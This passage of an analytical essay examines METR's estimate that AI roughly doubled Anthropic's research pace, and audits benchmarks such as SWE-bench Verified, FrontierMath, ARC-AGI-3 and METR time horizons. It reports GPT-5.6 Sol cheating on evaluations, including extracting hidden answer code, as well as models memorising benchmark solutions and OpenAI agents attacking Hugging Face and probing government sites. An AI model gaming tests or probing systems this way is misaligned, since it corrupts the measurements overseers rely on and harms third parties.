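The companies' records may also cover a mixture of models, including older or cheaper ones, whereas benchmark forecasts concern the best model. Anthropic, quoted by Ftrain, warns against comparing METR's horizons directly with use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, because in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. An agent will complete more tasks unaided in a test that lets it work undisturbed.

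Naam is probably right that a manager who used METR's chart to decide which tasks AI could finish for her would be badly disappointed. None of these objections comes close to explaining the gap between 16 minutes and nine hours. The exact factors of 33 and 41 are much less certain, and his claim about growth holds better at 80% reliability than at 50%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR formed a very different impression of the pace of progress when it examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and records of how much code people wrote. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evidence included three unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October.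 METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The report, published on 5 November, gives two separate estimates of how much progress sped up. The first, a 1.9-fold acceleration, is measured from scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The second is the team's overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

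METR's figure of 80% for AI's share applies only to the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, explains that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being a cause, since Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at about the time the acceleration began.

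Outsiders have to take the 80%, the most important number, largely on trust because they can't check it without the material Anthropic cut from METR's full report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the cuts. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says, plausibly, that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers to speed up too.

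### The dispute over the 1.9

The philosopher Toby Ord has a simpler reading of the published scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure near two. Those checks don't necessarily answer Ord, who accepts the scores but disputes what they imply about the trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

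Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI's own index has risen since late 2024. The periods overlap and the Epoch figure covers the whole field, so this ratio isn't a proper measure of OpenAI's acceleration, but it shows no sign of a doubling.

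A doubling would also require an enormous increase in what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the whole. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

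speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power grows as before, labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate rises to about ten times because researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, which makes new ones harder to find.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That figure falls within Cotra's range, a match Cotra finds striking, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. The 2025 trial gives a reason for doubt, since its developers overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 12 to eight, which is still within Cotra's range, but nobody knows whether the error stays that small when people claim much larger gains.

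OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff suggests a far lower figure. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size and the agents exactly make up for that loss, the remaining people are 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive with them. Cotra's formula then implies that algorithmic progress would be 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, total progress would be about 1.15 times as fast, close to the 1.17 from the indexes. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both numbers are rough and the survey question was hypothetical. But either OpenAI gains much less from AI than Anthropic does, or one of these ways of asking people is badly misleading.

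In July, Kwa (2026) considered Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the quality of the code had not changed. He added that some of his colleagues at METR disagreed and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

### What forecasters had expected

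Most forecasters had expected a smaller effect. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. If AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project concluded, the gain was two to five times what Greenblatt forecast. If Ord's 1.4 is right, METR's 80% share gives a factor of only 1.3, which is about the upper end of Greenblatt's forecast. Greenblatt himself said he had been seriously wrong, according to Rodriguez.

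Earlier, in November 2025, an Anthropic document had reported that its heaviest users estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times. In a thread that Wunan shared, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that such figures were inflated. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. Distrusting the surveys was reasonable, but some forecasters may have gone on to assume that the speed-up was small.

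In its published August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, which METR says was also too low. A factor of two matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security measures once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and that Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had passed the threshold.

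### How both findings can be true

Naam's 16 minutes is a level of performance and METR's factor of two is a rate of change, so a company's agents can be unreliable and still improve quickly. The two findings also concern different companies and different work. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, while OpenAI's records include requests that are vague, unfinished or dependent on other people's code. If progress is faster on the first kind of task, the gap between the index and the records will grow every month, as Naam says it is doing.

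Agents that often fail can still speed up research a lot, provided that people can check their results quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and it takes her half an hour to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. At the 23% success rate from March, she spends an average of 2 hours and 49 minutes per task and works 1.07 times as fast as she would without the agent. At October's 46%, she spends 2 hours and 7 minutes and works 1.4 times as fast. Her gain in speed has grown about sixfold in seven months.

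METR's findings are consistent with this, since Anthropic's staff said AI mainly helped them rather than working alone. One told METR that they had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. One success in ten may be enough for that kind of search, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a system that has to run for a week without supervision. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against forecasts of full automation than against METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

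### Measurements that could settle it

The most useful data would come from a fixed, random sample of real research requests that several companies gave to each new model, released or not. People who know the project would do some of the same tasks while being timed. Reviewers would record whether each failure came from the agent, the instructions or a broken tool. Naam's case would be much stronger if the 80% horizon on this sample still grew slowly after the impossible requests were removed. If the horizon doubled every four months, most of the slow growth he found would be due to the records.

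Such a sample would not show how much AI speeds up a whole company. Measuring that would require varying researchers' access to AI. METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but expects even more people to refuse. An easier experiment would give some teams the newest model and others last year's for a few weeks at a time. Researchers might dislike that too. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred having the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help and a model from 2024.

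Some of the missing evidence already exists. McCandlish has promised an analysis by Anthropic of how fast the company is progressing. If Anthropic published the size of each model's training run with its index score, other researchers could test whether Mythos was a single jump, as Ord suspects, or part of a steeper trend.

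## Audits of the benchmarks that forecasts rely on

Surveys, tournaments and timeline models rely on a small number of benchmarks, which their maintainers often change while forecasts are still open. As a result, it can be unclear whether a forecast came true, even if it stated a date, a probability and an exact threshold.

### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from real bugs in public software. A model's fix is accepted if it passes tests based on the original repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case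 the tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

Some of those 82 problems must have been solvable, because the models Epoch AI tested had between them solved 87% of all the problems in the benchmark. If none of the 82 had been solvable, the highest possible score would have been about 84%. The median AI Digest forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 would then have been out of reach from the start, and the actual score of 80.9% would have been close to the maximum.

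Memorization may explain part of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling the software's release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Because faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, nobody can rescale 80.9% to get a model's true ability.

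The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the software projects to review fixes that the automatic grader had passed, and found that many were not good enough to merge.

Epoch AI had cited an error rate of 5% to 10%, well below the 16% that 82 faulty problems would imply. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. Forecasters who switch benchmarks on such recommendations have to start a new trend each time.

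Epoch AI also had to repair its own mathematics benchmark. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review done partly by AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that scores rose but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar.

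Correcting a benchmark can change models' scores even when their rankings stay stable, which matters for forecasts of a particular score. Suppose a model finds the right answer to 60% of the problems, but the answer key is wrong for a quarter of those. The model scores 45% before the correction and 60% afterwards, so a question about whether it will pass 50% could resolve either way, depending on which key is used. The AI Digest's FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was less than one point off, but it was scored on the uncorrected problems, so its accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

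### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model can keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

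| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected ARC-AGI-3 scores far more than the amount of reasoning did. A forecast that the best score would pass 90% in 2026 came true in September with the Provider Adapter, but Astra scored well below that with the Standard harness.

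ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to test every company's model under the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, criticized this harness for discarding a model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history became too long. Changing those two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that the effect is large.

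The Provider Adapter is probably a better guide to what customers will experience, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its products, but the Standard harness is better for comparing companies. Mixing scores from the two exaggerates progress. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

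### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports what happens to the 50% horizon under three ways of treating such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
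|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. Depending on the rule, tasks of that length could be beyond the model's 50% horizon, exactly at it or within it.

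Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants the work done as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if no shortcut had existed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If this model's result had decided the January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, the forecast would have failed under the standard rule and come true under the other two.

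METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is reasonable when judging a model's risks, but a result interpreted using the trend can't also be used to test it.

### A mistake in the curve-fitting

An estimate can also change when nobody has touched the tasks or the answers. Until March 2026, METR's software chose each model's success curve, with slope β, by maximizing

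10 × (fit to the results) − β²

The second term penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed on most of the suite, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest tasks. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so these models' 50% horizons were too long. The penalty also generally made 80% horizons too short.

METR (2026) cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. That equals at most about a third of a doubling, or nearly six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. A forecaster who started from the January table and was graded on the corrected figures would seem to have forecast too high.

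Other reasonable choices have larger effects. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours despite the better results, because the new curve was steeper. Most of the alternatives stay within the published confidence intervals, so the answer to a question that depends on a difference of an hour or two mostly reflects METR's statistical choices.

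### A category that disappeared

After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, the AI Digest's organisers left that question out of the scores. This was fair, but it affects how accurate the forecasters look. Counting persuasion as a "no" would have lowered the Brier score for OpenAI's ratings from 0.26 to 0.23, and counting it as a "yes" would have raised it to 0.28. The forecasters would have done better than a constant forecast of 50% with a "no" and worse with a "yes".

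Dropping unresolved questions can also bias a larger set of questions. If companies tend to remove a category when its rating is about to rise, the remaining questions will include too few increases. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but it both assigns the ratings and decides which categories to rate.

### An audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data were insufficient without strong extra assumptions. The preprint covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Predicting time horizons from training compute requires both figures for the same systems. Costa had estimates of training compute for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven.

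None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no training estimate, including every one released in 2026. A line fitted to the seven systems with both figures is therefore weak evidence about the newest models, which forecasters care about most.

Much of the evidence also came from METR, whose time horizons made up 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. That percentage partly reflects how Costa counted, because METR gives each of the 26 systems both a 50% and an 80% horizon, which would account for all 52. Counting each system once leaves METR with 26 of 45 results (58%). This is still a lot of evidence to rest on one set of tasks, because a flaw in those tasks could affect every result based on them.

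#### Linking two versions of a test

When a test changes, researchers can link the versions by measuring some systems on both. For METR's original suite and its January 2026 revision, Costa uses

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon) + error

Here β is the slope of the link, not of METR's success curve. If β is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same amount and the doubling time stays the same. If β is above 1, horizons grow faster on the new suite, and the doubling time is divided by β. Costa estimates β at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing METR's doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found with the new suite. This match doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because both calculations use many of the same models.

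Only seven systems appear in both sets of results that Costa compares, which is too few for a precise link. The standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is a system's old horizon on the log scale, x̄ is the average of those values and s is the typical distance of the points from the line. Adding systems makes the sum larger and the estimate more precise, and so does choosing systems that are further apart. Costa calculates that with these seven, β would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 31 systems.

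Differences too small to detect can still cause large errors in a long-range forecast. With a seven-month doubling time, horizons grow 35-fold in three years. If β is 1.25, the same trend corresponds to 86-fold growth on the new suite.

The seven systems are also badly spaced. Two are early versions of GPT-4, with old horizons under ten minutes, and the old horizons of the other five range from about one to five hours. In the values METR published in January, the slope is about 1.26 for all seven but only about 1.03 for the five newer models. (Costa's 1.206 probably uses METR's later corrections.) The evidence for a slope above 1 therefore depends almost entirely on two old models. Costa checked the result by leaving out one system at a time, which can't detect this dependence because at least one GPT-4 version always remains.

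The choice of scale can also matter. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa finds a slope of 0.98 using log-odds and 1.31 using raw percentages. An analyst could conclude from the log-odds that the new test only shifted the scores, or from the raw percentages that it stretched them.

One author did all this work. He selected the systems partly for the analysis he had planned, and he lists four known omissions. The 73% applies only to his collection. A different selection would change the percentages, but it probably wouldn't add many recent closed models with known training computation, because companies rarely disclose that figure.

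### Problems that better benchmarks don't remove

Even if benchmarks were perfect, tournament organisers would tend to choose questions that are easy to settle. Anyone can look up a published score, while finding out whether AI has changed how firms make decisions would take a large study. A forecaster's average score then depends on the mix of questions. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 on benchmark questions and 0.30 on questions about wider effects would average 0.12 in a tournament with nine benchmark questions for every question about effects, and 0.20 in one with equal numbers of each.

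Related questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If every pair of n questions has the same correlation ρ, then

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent questions. A hundred questions with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much as nine independent ones, and adding more at that correlation could never raise the equivalent number above ten.

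One company's decision can affect many forecasting questions. OpenAI paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Pauses like these could delay results on several benchmarks, and the resulting errors of someone who had forecast steady progress on all of them would amount to a single mistake.

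Pauses also make conditional forecasts hard to settle. Take the forecast "If no leading company pauses training, AI will automate most coding by the end of 2027." It isn't clear whether two weeks without one type of training counts as a pause. If the forecast fails, its author can say that the condition wasn't met. Even with a clear rule, conditional forecasts give people little reason to be careful. If the condition has a chance c of being met, someone who believes q but states p expects an added Brier penalty of only

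c × (p − q)²

When c is 5%, exaggerating by 20 percentage points costs an average of 0.002.

Forecasts can also change what people do. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model would reach the critical level of cyber risk, and that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. If an outsider had given a 60% chance of a serious attack by Astra, and those controls prevented it, the forecaster would receive a Brier penalty of 0.36 for a warning that may have been accurate when made. A forecast of rapid progress can instead help make itself come true, by attracting money that speeds progress up.

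It helps to forecast OpenAI's response separately. The outsider could give a 60% chance of an attack if work continues unchanged, a 10% chance with stricter controls, and a 50% chance that OpenAI adopts those controls. The overall chance of an attack is then 35%. Observers can check whether OpenAI adopted the controls and whether an attack happened, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had chosen differently.

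### Writing questions that survive a change

A fallback rule could have kept the persuasion question answerable. For example, the organisers could have written, "If OpenAI removes this category, three named reviewers will decide whether its latest model meets the old criteria for a high rating." A question about a conditional forecast needs similar detail, such as the minimum length of a pause and which kinds of training count.

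The criteria for a benchmark question should specify the benchmark version, the harness, how cheating is treated and the date the score will be read. Some organisations already make this easier. Epoch AI keeps the old version of FrontierMath available, METR publishes results for both of its suites, and ARC Prize plans to report scores from both harnesses.

Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes, and published answers can end up in training data. A sensible compromise is to settle the forecast on the frozen version and report the corrected result beside it. The software that runs the test also has to stay the same. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and substantially upgraded its set-up in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

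Testing the same models with both the old and new methods shows how much a change in method affects the results. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR concluded that the new software explained only a small part of the changes in its January table.

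METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which researchers can keep using after a company stops offering them. A panel of about 30 models, ranging from weak to strong, would make the next link between old and new tasks far more precise than the current one.

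Independent graders matter most when a company has a stake in the result. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

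Readers who can check the work don't have to trust the grader as much. For its benchmark of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It links to the full record of a successful attempt and to a proof that a computer can verify, where these have been published. A proof can't settle forecasts about jobs or business decisions, but organisers can name graders with no stake in the outcome before the question opens and have them publish their reasons.
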